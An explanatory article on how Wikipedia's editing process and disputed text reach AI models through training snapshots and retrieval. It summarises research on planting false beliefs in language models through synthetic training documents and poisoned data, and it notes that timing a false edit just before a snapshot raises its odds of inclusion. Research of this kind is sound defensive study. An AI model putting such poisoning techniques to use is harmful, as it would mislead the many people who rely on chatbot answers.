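# Wikipedia governance and the beliefs of AI models

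## How Wikipedia is edited and how its text reaches AI models

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers have written and maintained since Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger founded it in January 2001. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn partly from its text, and chatbots can look up its articles when answering questions. What volunteers decide about a disputed event or person can therefore reach people who never open the encyclopedia. The extent of this influence, and how easily someone could exploit it, depend on how editors agree on wording and how AI developers collect and use text.

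In early 2026, Wikipedia had over 65 million articles in more than 300 languages, nearly 15 billion views a month and 324 edits a minute, according to the Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that hosts it. It has since passed 68 million articles. Each language edition is a separate encyclopedia with its own editors and rules. The English edition is the largest, with around 7 million of the 66 million articles that Pew Research Center (2026) found in Wikimedia's statistics for December 2025.

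Page views capture less of the audience than they used to. Google now shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, with search results. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports on a University of Washington paper, which estimates that these summaries cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, though Google disputes the measure. The Foundation estimated that human page views in October 2025 were 8% lower than a year earlier. *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (King's College London, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of Wikipedia use in 12 languages, six of them with access to ChatGPT. Use had not fallen in either group since ChatGPT's release in 2022, but it had grown more slowly where the chatbot was available. The loss of readers looks modest so far, but someone who reads Wikipedia's wording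 in a chatbot's answer does not see the article's warning banners or the argument behind it.

### Edits, administrators and the Foundation

An edit is any saved change to a page, from a moved comma to a rewritten article. On most pages anyone can make one without giving a name, and readers see the result at once. The software keeps every earlier version in the page's revision history, a public log of which account changed what and when. This lets an editor undo another editor's change and restore an earlier version in a click or two, which is called a revert. When editors who want different text keep reverting each other, this is called an edit war. Every article has a talk page, where they are supposed to discuss the disagreement instead. If they can't agree there, they can open a request for comment, which invites other editors to give their views.

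Administrators are experienced editors whom the community has trusted with extra tools. They can delete pages, block accounts and protect articles by limiting who may edit them. The mildest common form of protection stops the newest accounts from editing, and the strictest allows only administrators to edit. On paper, these tools don't give administrators more say than other editors over what an article should contain. In Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026), Ryan McGrady, a researcher and longtime volunteer, counted slightly more than 800 administrators on the English edition, not all of them active, down from almost 1,800 in 2011. Over roughly the same period, the number of contributors held steady at about 40,000 while the encyclopedia kept growing, so each article now has fewer people watching it.

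The Foundation runs the site and raises donations, and it has left the content to volunteers. University of Technology Sydney's *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025) reports that the Foundation had mostly limited its guidance to subjects such as privacy and ethics, but in March 2025 it set up a working group to standardise neutrality policies across all the language editions, then 342 of them. This involves the Foundation more in the rules on content, though not in the wording of particular articles. The Foundation can also ban people. When it banned one user of the English edition in 2019, 21 administrators resigned in the dispute that followed. A government or company that wants a sentence changed will usually get further by persuading editors, or by providing its own, than by writing to the Foundation.

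### The three content policies

Three policies govern what may go into an article:

- **Neutral point of view:** articles represent published views in proportion to their weight in reliable sources.
- **Verifiability:** readers must be able to check every claim against a reliable published source.
- **No original research:** editors may not add their own findings, or combine several sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states.

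Wikipedia's verifiability policy shapes disputes more than a newcomer might expect. It once described the test for including a claim as "verifiability, not truth". By April 2024 that phrase had moved to a footnote, but an editor who is certain of a fact still needed a reliable source that had already published it.

Suppose the fictional Varnholt Dam collapsed in 1962. An editor adds to its Wikipedia article that the operator knew of the crack a month before the collapse, and cites a newspaper feature. A second editor, whose father worked at the dam, knows that the operator learned of the crack only the day before. Wikipedia doesn't allow a correction based on personal knowledge alone, so the second editor has to challenge the newspaper feature or find a better source.

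An editor can challenge it in several ways. Reliability can depend on the article itself, its writer, the newspaper or the publisher, so a respected paper may still be a poor source on a question of engineering. The feature may not directly support the sentence, for example if the reporter wrote only that "staff" had seen a crack. If several other accounts contradict the feature, the neutrality policy calls for giving it less room or attributing the claim to the newspaper by name. The burden of proof lies first with whoever adds or restores the sentence. Once that editor has offered a source in good faith, anyone who wants to remove the sentence must name a specific problem with it.

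Wikipedia's editors must rely on reliable published sources, so an argument about a dam can become an argument about whether a newspaper is reliable. This rule suits strangers who cannot check one another's expertise, and it keeps out many invented claims. But it also means that articles inherit the faults of the published record. Editors can easily defend an error that several good newspapers have repeated, and they cannot add a true claim that nobody has published. Sources do not have to be neutral, so editors must balance them. Anyone who can influence which sources count as reliable can influence every article that depends on those sources.

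### From an article into a model

Suppose the sentence about the operator enters the article on 25 February, and the second editor corrects it on 6 March, citing a historian's book on the collapse. During those nine days, the uncorrected sentence could reach AI models by two quite different routes.

The training route starts with a snapshot, a copy of Wikipedia taken at one moment for use as training data. A snapshot from 1 March contains the false sentence. Developers usually strip out footnotes and formatting, and they have little reason to include the talk page, so the model is trained on the claim without its newspaper source or the dispute about it. The article may also enter the training data through a general web crawl, with whatever wording it had on the day of the crawl.

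Developers then filter the text they have collected. Few companies publish their full method, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a model saw a given text in training, describes the training data for OLMo 2. Most of the data's seven parts are specialised collections, such as academic papers, mathematics and computer code. For the general web pages, the developers removed duplicates, scored the rest with a small automatic classifier and kept the top 10%. Wikipedia's text came in separately, as a ready-made part of an older collection. A filter like this can remove spam and gibberish, but it scores each page as a whole and would probably miss an article that has "a month" where it should have "a day", because the article reads just as well as the correct one.

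The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that came next a little more likely. After many such adjustments, the model may or may not complete "The operator knew of the crack" with "a month before". The smaller OLMo 2 models were trained on 4 trillion tokens, of which the dam sentence would make up roughly one part in 300 billion. A model is more likely to learn a claim that many other pages repeat, and developers also tend to give Wikipedia more weight than ordinary web pages.

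Researchers can estimate from the outside which version of an article a model learned. *Dated Data* (2024) did this with 5,000 Wikipedia articles, drawing on the encyclopedia's list of most frequently edited pages and collecting a version of each for every month over seven years. The measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

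where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually appeared. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1, and worse prediction gives higher numbers. If a model's perplexity is lowest on the versions from one particular March, its Wikipedia text probably dates from about then, whatever cutoff date its developer announces. The method dates a large body of text. It would not reveal whether the model had taken in one sentence about a dam.

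Later training can still alter what the model learned. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a newer model family from the same institute, describes a second stage, midtraining, on 100 billion tokens from a new pool of data that includes synthetic mathematics and reasoning problems. After that, developers generally train a model on examples of good answers. These stages might make the model more cautious about blaming named parties for disasters, or might happen to include a correct account of the collapse. But midtraining is meant to improve general abilities, not to check whether Wikipedia has since changed old claims.

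Wikipedia text can reach a model through retrieval, which means looking up documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model with the question. This requires no training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. For example, if someone asks a chatbot why the Varnholt Dam failed, the chatbot's software runs a search, picks out passages from the results and gives them to the model, which writes its answer from them. If the software reads the live article, a sentence saved at noon can be in an answer a few minutes later. If it reads a stored copy from a search index, the delay depends on how long the index takes to refresh.

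Elena Simperl, a computer scientist who worked on the King's College London research, said that AI developers' scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, were putting so much load on Wikipedia's servers that the servers struggled to keep up. She added that AI summaries in web search were using Wikipedia's material without crediting it. Some companies have formal arrangements with Wikimedia. A BusinessDay report on the encyclopedia's 25th anniversary lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the partners that depend on Wikimedia's data.

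### How long a false sentence lasts

After the correction of 6 March, a chatbot that fetches the live article gives the right account from the next question onwards, and one that relies on a stored copy does so once the copy refreshes. A model trained on the 1 March snapshot keeps whatever it absorbed in its parameters until the developer retrains or replaces it, which may take months or years. The same chatbot can therefore give both answers on the same day, the corrected one when it searches and the old one when it answers from memory.

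Replacing a model may not help if the new one learns from old text. According to *OLMo-Detect*, the Wikipedia portion of OLMo 2's data came from Dolma 1.7, an earlier collection by the institute. Reusing a cleaned collection saves work and does no harm for most articles, but where editors have since corrected a passage, new models still learn from the uncorrected version.

Developers do not retrain a model every time Wikipedia changes, partly because retraining takes a lot of computing. *TemporalWiki* (2022) pointed out that most of the encyclopedia is identical from one snapshot to the next, so training on all of it again mostly repeats text the model has already seen. It proposed comparing consecutive snapshots and training only on what was new or different. *Carpe Diem* (2023) built a test on the same idea. It started with a model trained on the full Wikipedia of February 2023, extracted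 the changes up to August, and asked about both the updated facts and the outdated ones they replaced. Training on changes is a reasonable way to deliver a correction, but it also delivers every other change. *TemporalWiki* warns that an update to Wikipedia is not always an update to what the world knows. If an edit war has left the wrong version in place on the day of the second snapshot, the model will be trained on the error.

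Whether a falsehood reaches models through training therefore depends heavily on timing. The median time for editors to remove obvious vandalism is a few minutes. If a falsehood stands for five minutes at a random time, a copy made once a month has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of including it. For the dam sentence, which stood for nine days, the chance is about three in ten. Plausible falsehoods can last far longer. In May 2005 an anonymous editor wrote in the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler that he had been a suspect in the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and the claim stayed up for four months. Monthly copies would have included it about four times. On this arithmetic, training data contains very little crude vandalism and a fair sample of the errors that nobody noticed or that one side managed to defend. Someone who knows when the copy will be made can raise the chance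 of a falsehood being included by editing just beforehand.

A false sentence can also outlive its correction if a publication repeats it. Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids editors to cite Wikipedia itself, sites that mirror it or publications that rely on it, because an error could otherwise be used as evidence for itself. Chatbots make this rule harder to apply. If a reporter takes the month-old crack from a chatbot's answer and prints it without naming the source, an editor who later finds the article cannot easily trace the claim to those nine days in the Varnholt entry. The editor could then cite the article in good faith to restore the sentence.

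## What "model belief" and "control point" mean

Whether Wikipedia controls what AI models believe depends on what "control" and "believe" mean. A chatbot can repeat the false sentence about the Varnholt Dam for several reasons, only one of which is that training on the edited article changed what the model relies on. Many sources influence models without giving anyone control over those models.

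### What counts as a belief

A model belief is a claim that a model asserts and relies on across differently worded questions and tasks. A model that believes the dam's operator knew of the crack a month before the collapse gives that answer however a user words the question. It also uses the claim in other tasks, for example to conclude that the operator had time to empty the reservoir.

The definition concerns behaviour and leaves open whether a model has anything like a human state of mind. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophy paper, points out that people could learn facts from a model that merely stores the information and doesn't know anything. Someone who asks about the dam gets the same wrong answer whether the model has a state of mind or only stores the information.

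Some researchers use a looser definition. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) borrows one from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who counts a model as believing something if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked directly. This is easier to measure, but a model could meet the definition by giving the same wrong date whenever it is asked, even if it ignores that date when drafting a timeline of the disaster. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has stricter criteria, including accuracy, coherence and whether the model uses the belief.

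It could have turned out that models have no beliefs even in the behavioural sense, because their answers to related questions don't hang together. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. In each area they took 500 cases and put 16 different requests to the model about every case. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For yes-or-no decisions the formula was

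logit Pr(yes | z) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and a and b are constants for each kind of request. For highly capable models, the predictions put held-out answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. So "belief" is a useful word for what capable models do, at least on yes-or-no questions with uncertain answers. It fits small models less well, and researchers often experiment on those because they are cheap to train.

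### Reciting, associating and repeating a page

A model that has memorised a passage may complete "The operator knew of the crack" with "a month before" and still answer "a day" when a user asks how much warning the operator had. Such a model has stored only the wording. A tester can detect this by asking for the same fact in other words or by reversing the question ("What did the operator learn in the month before the collapse?").

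Training can also lead a model to associate two topics without giving it a definite belief about them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes such associations in models trained on invented documents. One set of documents gave a false account of how American regulators had approved Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The model then brought up Relyvrio when a user asked what to consider before choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing ordinary web text into the training and marking the invented documents with a special prefix reduced these stray mentions but left the false beliefs largely intact. A model might also have an association without a belief. For example, it might mention negligence whenever the Varnholt Dam comes up but have no stable answer about when the operator knew. To tell association from belief, a tester has to make the model choose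 between the true and false versions, or give it a task whose result depends on which one is right.

Repeating a retrieved page is harder to distinguish from belief, because the model's answers can look the same while the page is in its context. Models also often defer to such pages. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a false claim far more often when the prompt credited it to a reliable-looking outside source than when it was only the user's belief. Text presented as the official result of a lookup tool was particularly persuasive.

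In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts into the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the unmodified model's answers met this standard 9% of the time. When it accepted a fact, it nearly always cited the prompt. Training it on documents about ten thousand other false facts raised the figure to 86%. But when the researchers asked the trained model whether it was sure, and then told it that authoritative sources disagreed, it gave up claims from the prompt more readily than other models gave up the same kind of claim learned from training documents.

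Resistance to contrary evidence helps distinguish claims a model has stored from those it has temporarily adopted. A high score is not a sign of good judgment, since a sensible reader should give way to a good source.

### Planting a falsehood through training text

Slocum and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether training text can produce beliefs in this full sense. They chose 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news events to an inverse cube law of gravity. For each fact, they had another AI model write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that treated the fact as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Researchers call this method synthetic document fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of text.

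One planted fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. The trained model relied on the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. A second model then argued against the claim for four turns. The trained model usually kept defending it, and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. When the researchers put the false fact in the prompt instead, the model used it in the tasks but often abandoned it in the debate.

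Absurd claims took hold less firmly. The model with the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers also tested a smaller model with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could distinguish most planted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones.

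False beliefs typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, to appear, which is far more than one sentence in one article. When the researchers added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief, only the absurd claims were believed less. If ordinary training works the same way, a developer might gain little by preserving Wikipedia's "disputed" banners.

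Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a much wider gap between what models say and what they do. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country, and trained matching copies on the true statements. The models then played a game in which a simple program has to pick the capital from eight cities on a board by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four given cities. The program can recover from one wrong answer. Because it always follows the same rule, its pick can change only if the model's answers change.

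When tested directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, the program picked the false capital on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than with the truthfully trained copies. The game is a demanding test because a single wrong answer cannot make the false capital win. Even so, a tester who had asked only "What is the capital of France?" would have badly overestimated the effect on decisions.

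A tester could also underestimate it. At half the dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those facts, which seemed unaffected, accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which a correct pick changed to the false one. Some of the damage also didn't match the planted claim. With Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, the program picked the right capital on 61.7% of boards, compared with 88.1% with the model's truthful copy, and on most of the lost boards it picked a third city that was neither the true capital nor the planted one.

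False cake temperatures spread into other tasks and false capitals mostly didn't, probably in part because the training text about capitals was less varied, consisting of short statements that followed templates. The models and tasks also differed. Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how different they were from one another. Paraphrases of a single text did about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on tasks that used the fact indirectly. Repeating one Wikipedia sentence, or collecting it from a dozen sites that mirror the encyclopedia, gives even less variety. On this evidence, a false edit that stays on Wikipedia is more likely to make a model answer direct questions wrongly than to affect how it reasons in other tasks. The edit becomes more dangerous once journalists and textbook writers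 have restated it in their own words.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken some kind of legal action against 183 people, and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 accounts of the fires included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 included the figure 183.

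The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the correct count of 24 that mentioned "arrests for arson" still produced the arson story in 58.3% of answers, while passages with the inflated count and accurate legal wording never did. The experiment covered one model and one story, and its results varied a lot between training runs. It is still the experiment closest to a Wikipedia dispute, where editors may agree on every number and argue for months about what to call the event.

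Later correction worked better when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones. When they had replaced the true ones, retraining on the truth restored the direct answers almost completely, but accuracy in the game was 10.8%, no better than guessing among eight cities. Clean models that went through the same retraining scored 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, corrected models scored 82.7%, with no consistent gap between them and clean models. This second result probably applies better to Wikipedia, since accurate reports usually exist elsewhere on the web when an article contains an error.

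### What makes something a control point

A control point is a place where a small, deliberate change alters the output of many downstream systems, and those systems do not correct the change. A thermostat is a household example. Turning it slightly changes the temperature of every room, and the radiators do not reverse the change.

Influence is weaker than control. Everything in a model's training data influences it a little, including millions of forgotten blog posts, but nobody can use a forgotten blog post to steer a model toward the answer they want. A control point doesn't have to be the only source of a fact. Wikipedia could be one of many sources and still change which answer the model gives. The only surviving copy of a 1962 engineering report would be the sole source on the crack, but it wouldn't be a control point if it sat in an archive where nobody could alter it.

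Wikipedia edits can influence AI models without any security failure. An editor who wins a talk page argument with good sources has broken no rules and may have made the article more accurate, but the edit still reaches the models, and better security would not prevent that. The term "security hole", which people also use for Wikipedia, fits only the manipulation that does break its rules.

Suppose a thousand news stories and Wikipedia's article all report that the operator learned of the crack a day before the Varnholt collapse. An editor changes "a day" to "a month" in the article, and the change lasts, but the stories stay the same. A developer then trains a new model on the stories and the edited article.

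If models simply counted, the stories would win. If the developer shows the model the article five times for every time it shows a story, the model sees the article 5 times and the stories 1,000 times. Each showing of the article would have to count 200 times as much as a story to match them. Models might give encyclopedias that kind of weight, having learned that they are usually right. Slocum and colleagues found little sign of this, since it made hardly any difference whether they attributed their documents to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody. However, their documents all agreed with one another, so they never tested a trusted source against a doubtful one that contradicted it. They did find that clear, direct statements of a claim worked better than vague ones. That could help the article, which states the date in a plain sentence under the dam's name, while the stories may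 mention it many paragraphs in.

But if the chatbot retrieves only the article, it will probably answer "a month", regardless of how the thousand stories affected the model in training. The editor then controls the answer without having changed the model's beliefs, and loses that control if the search also returns two or three of the stories.

The number of news stories about a subject also matters. If there are three instead of a thousand, the Wikipedia article is a quarter of the written record even before anyone gives it extra weight. Wikipedia should therefore influence models most on obscure subjects. This is a problem for the people who worry most about that influence, because editors usually fight hardest over articles about events the press has covered exhaustively. The best reply from those who worry is that these fights are often about wording. A thousand stories may describe an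 event in twenty ways, and editors have to choose one for the article's first sentence.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for calling Wikipedia a control point runs like this:

1. Wikipedia's process, and not accuracy alone, fixes the text of disputed articles.
2. Small groups can steer that process.
3. The text reaches models with extra weight.
4. Models' answers change as a result.
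5. Developers do not correct for it.

If all five premises hold, a small group can change models' answers by changing an article. The stronger claim, that the group can change what models *believe*, also requires the changed answers in premise 4 to stay the same when the question is reworded, carry over into later decisions and hold up under some pushback.

Someone could refute premise 1 by collecting disputes later resolved by evidence such as a court judgment or a newly opened archive, and showing that the settled text had matched that evidence about as often as undisputed text does. The premise would also be weaker if separate groups of editors, working from the same sources, reliably arrived at the same account.

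Premise 2 would be false if organised efforts usually collapsed before their text could spread, or if they needed more people than a small group could muster to succeed. Examples of successful manipulation cannot establish the premise without a count of failed attempts. Cases where editors caught the culprits cannot refute it either, because the most skilful campaigns may have gone unnoticed.

Testing premise 3 requires knowing how often developers show models Wikipedia compared with its share of the collected text. Showing a source more often than its share would predict is called upweighting. If developers don't upweight Wikipedia and chatbots seldom retrieve it, the premise is false.

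Testing premise 4 requires an experiment. A model's agreement with an article proves little, since the editors and the model may have learned from the same newspapers. The clean test is to train two copies of a model on data that is identical except for the edit. Tian and Rizoiu added a third copy, trained on the same true text as the unedited copy but in a different random order, because even models trained on the same true text sometimes disagree. If the edited copy differs from the two unedited copies by no more than they differ from each other, the edit had no measurable effect.

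Premise 5 would be false if developers checked contested passages against other sources, or held back recent edits until they had lasted. It would also be false if later stages of training happened to remove the effect.

The premises must all be true for the same subject and the same models. A reader who thinks each one is 80% likely, given those before it, should think the conclusion is only about 33% likely. The premises are also matters of degree, and may well be true for a minor politician's biography but false for the article on the Second World War.

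### Who makes the argument, and who resists it

Critics who see poisoning make the argument most forcefully. In *Wikipedia as Infrastructure for Knowledge Poisoning*, published in September 2026 by the Israeli national security institute INSS, Shlomit Lir alleges that a coordinated network of editors has slanted the English edition against Israel, and calls AI systems "force multipliers" for that slant. Lir wants Israel to treat this as a strategic threat, adopt a national plan lasting decades, and open talks with AI companies. Lir suggests that the companies could label sensitive material from Wikipedia and show other sources beside it where research demonstrates persistent bias. That condition is sensible because it leaves premise 4 to be proved. Lir also acknowledges that Wikipedia has recently banned several prominent editors and restricted editing on sensitive topics, which counts somewhat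 against premise 2.

Some advocates see the same mechanism as an opportunity. Animal-welfare volunteers have added accurate, sourced passages to articles about companies and politicians, and supporters recommend the tactic as an inexpensive way to influence AI models. Their argument depends on the same five premises as Lir's. Their example also shows why accuracy doesn't settle the matter, since a campaign can add only true statements and still decide which facts a model mentions.

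Wikipedia's defenders tend to agree that it matters a great deal. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes it as more important than ever to the internet's infrastructure, and counts authoritarianism and AI among the threats to it. For defenders, premise 1 is hardly an accusation, since any encyclopedia needs a process for settling disputes. They also have reason to distrust remedies involving governments. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that repressive governments have sent volunteer editors to penal colonies, and that the Wikimedia Foundation is expanding its human rights team to protect them.

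Other sceptics think that the critics are focusing on the wrong source. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), a study of false claims planted in the comment sections of ordinary websites, reports that Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training collection. This figure doesn't refute premise 3, because a source's share of the documents doesn't measure its influence on the model. But someone who wanted to mislead a model and had no particular interest in encyclopedias might reasonably start elsewhere.

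## How a disputed article settles

Premise 1 is that Wikipedia's process, and not accuracy alone, determines the text of disputed articles. In the Varnholt Dam example, one correction ended the matter, and most pages develop about as peacefully. Suppose instead that Alder, the editor who added "a month", comes back to defend it against Birch, the editor who changed it to "a day".

### From the first revert to settled text

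Alder reverts Birch's correction, and the article again gives the operator a month's warning. Neither editor has done anything wrong so far. Under the "bold, revert, discuss" cycle, which is widely cited advice on the English edition, editors should make changes boldly, revert changes they find unacceptable and then talk. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) points out that many reverts have nothing to do with conflict.

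If Alder and Birch keep reverting each other, they run into the three-revert rule, which forbids any editor to make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. The community adopted the rule in 2004, and it reportedly halved the number of reverts. Administrators can block editors who break it, and also those who keep reverting more slowly to stay under the limit. Because the rule counts each editor's reverts separately, if a friend joins Alder, the pair have six reverts a day to Birch's three, and the larger side can keep its text in place until an administrator steps in. The longest chain of reverts that researchers had found by 2020 was in the biography of Atatürk, Turkey's first president, where 20 editors made 105 reverts in 2008.

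On the talk page, Alder cites the newspaper feature and Birch cites the historian's book. They may agree on wording such as "accounts differ on when the operator learned of the crack". If not, they can ask an uninvolved editor for a third opinion, or go to a noticeboard where volunteers try to mediate. Few of the noticeboard's cases have been resolved. Of 2,520 cases up to mid-2020, 237 ended in a resolution and 149 in failure, and volunteers closed the other 2,134 without any result.

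The more formal step is a request for comment. Birch posts a neutral question, such as whether the article should say that the operator knew a month before the collapse. A bot alerts uninvolved editors, and anyone can answer, normally for 30 days. Another editor then judges the consensus and closes the discussion with a short summary. The closer is supposed to weigh arguments by how well they follow policy, so ten editors who simply trust the newspaper should lose to three who show that the feature never gave a date. If the closer finds no consensus, the article usually keeps the wording it had before the dispute, which favours the editors who wrote it.

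Many requests for comment concern emphasis more than fact. After a New York jury convicted Donald Trump in May 2024, an experienced editor added "convicted felon" to the first sentence of his biography. Another experienced editor removed the words 38 minutes later, saying they should wait until a request for comment ended. An editor could accept the verdict and still object to putting it in the first sentence.

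An administrator can protect the page at any point. In a bad edit war, they may lock it fully, the strictest level of protection, for several days. The lock usually freezes whichever version is up, and editors have long joked that administrators always protect the wrong one.

Once a dispute is over, the wording becomes settled text, which lasts because no side can or will change it. Editors defend it by linking to the old discussion whenever they revert a newcomer who wants to reopen the dispute. Some also leave a warning in the article's source code, where only editors will see it. Consensus can change, but changing it generally takes new sources or new supporters.

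### Four ways a dispute ends

A dispute ends when the editors agree, one side tires and gives up, someone formally closes the discussion, or an administrator locks the article. A sentence's survival is better evidence of its accuracy in some of these cases than in others, but the article's text doesn't show readers, or models trained on it, which one occurred.

Agreement between opponents is the best evidence of accuracy. Alder and Birch each had a reason to look for mistakes in the other's source, so a sentence they both accept has been checked by two critical readers. Agreement among people who already thought alike is much weaker evidence. Opponents can also agree by becoming vague. "Accounts differ" would be true of the Varnholt Dam even if one account were plainly wrong. Some agreements have little to do with accuracy. Wikipedia editors argued from about December 2012 to February 2013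 over whether "Into" in *Star Trek Into Darkness* should have a capital I, and agreed that it should, according to *List of edit wars on Wikipedia*.

Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012) read talk pages for *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* and concluded that debates rarely end on the merits. They usually saw them end through outside intervention, exhaustion or one side's greater numbers. This was an impression from reading, and the researchers gave no count to support it, so it doesn't show how often the better-sourced side wins. There is some reason to hope that this side wins more often than chance, because an editor with a good source can answer each challenge by pointing to the same page, while the opponent must keep finding new objections. But when a debate ends in exhaustion, the result mostly reflects stamina, and a well-sourced editor may still lose to one with more free time.

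Sometimes a dispute ends because the event behind it dies down. During the edit war over the article on Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, the Arbitration Committee barred several editors from subjects relating to sex and gender. The edit war continued, then subsided as the campaign lost momentum in 2015.

A formal closure shows that an uninvolved editor found one side's reading of the published sources more persuasive. That is some evidence of accuracy, provided the sources are good and the participants presented them fairly. The result also depends on who takes part. In deletion debates, for example, where editors decide whether an article should exist, more than 160,000 people had commented by about 2018, but 1,218 of them had written over half the comments. The first comment also helped predict the result, which suggests that later participants partly follow earlier ones.

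Many requests for comment never produce a decision. Jane Im and colleagues at the University of Michigan, MIT and the Wikimedia Foundation studied 7,316 of them, and Im (2018) published the data as *rfc.sql*. About a third went unresolved, MIT News reported, partly because of poorly worded opening arguments and excessive bickering. Some attracted too little interest from experienced editors, and others attracted so many comments that nobody wanted to close them. The researchers also trained a model to predict which requests would go stale. According to Campus Technology's *Predictive Model Identifies Wikipedia Arguments that Will Never Get Resolved* (2018), it was right 75% of the time within a week of the dispute's start. If two-thirds of requests get resolved, always guessing "resolved" would be right about 67% of the time, so the model is a modest improvement.

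Some version of the article stays up while a request is unresolved, so Birch could have the better argument about the dam and still lose because nobody closed the discussion.

A locked article shows whichever version was up when an administrator locked it, so the lock is not evidence that the text is accurate. Most locks are short, and readers soon get a version that somebody has chosen, but a copy made during the lock keeps the frozen text.

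### Measuring an edit war

Yasseri and colleagues wanted a measure that would identify fights between committed editors and work in any language. Counting reverts wasn't enough, because popular pages attract vandals and other editors often revert them. The researchers compared every version of an article with the earlier ones. If a new version was identical to an old one, its editor had reverted whoever made the first change after that old version. They kept only mutual reverts, where two editors had each reverted the other at some point.

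Their controversy measure is

M = E × Σ min(Nᵢ, Nⱼ)

where E is the number of editors who took part in mutual reverts, and Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of edits that two mutually reverting editors have made to that article. The sum runs over all such pairs except the one with the largest value. Taking the smaller edit count gives little weight to fights with vandals, whom administrators tend to block before they have made many edits. Multiplying by E makes a war between large groups count for more. Leaving out the top pair prevents one private feud from making an article look controversial.

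Suppose Alder has made 40 edits to the dam article, Birch 25, Cedar 10 and a vandal 2. Three pairs have reverted each other: Alder and Birch, Alder and Cedar, and Birch and the vandal. The smaller edit counts in these pairs are 25, 10 and 2. Leaving out the top pair, the sum is 12. Four editors took part, so M = 4 × 12 = 48. If only Alder and Birch had reverted each other, M would be zero.

Then a television documentary blames the operator, and six new editors arrive. Each makes 20 edits to the article and trades reverts with Alder. They add 6 × 20 = 120 to the sum, bringing it to 132, and E rises to 10, so M is now 1,320.

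Yasseri and colleagues compared scores with human judgments and chose M = 1,000 as the threshold for a controversial article. They had checked the measure in six languages. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014), by an overlapping team, reports that an independent study ranked the measure among the most reliable ways to find very controversial articles. But the measure only detects reverts that restore an earlier version exactly. If Birch puts back "a day" and also fixes a comma, the software misses the revert. The measure may therefore understate disputes in which editors keep rewording one another's sentences.

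The results came from a January 2010 copy of the English edition. About 12,000 of its 3.2 million articles (roughly 0.4%) scored above 1,000, and fewer than 100 scored above a million. Yasseri and colleagues estimated that close to 99% of articles develop smoothly. The disputed share was probably higher among the most-read articles. An earlier analysis of highly edited or highly viewed articles found that about 12% of talk page discussion was devoted to reverts and vandalism.

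They sorted the controversial articles by how M grew with each edit:

- **Consensus:** M rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.
- **Temporary consensus:** periods of war and peace alternate. In 44 articles about settled facts, the average distance between wars was about 1,300 edits.
- **Never-ending war:** M keeps rising, and even a temporary peace never takes hold.

Most controversial articles belonged to the first or last type. Consensus became rarer as M increased, and above about a million only endless wars remained. M is a running total that almost never falls, so a high score shows how much editors have fought over an article, not whether they are still fighting.

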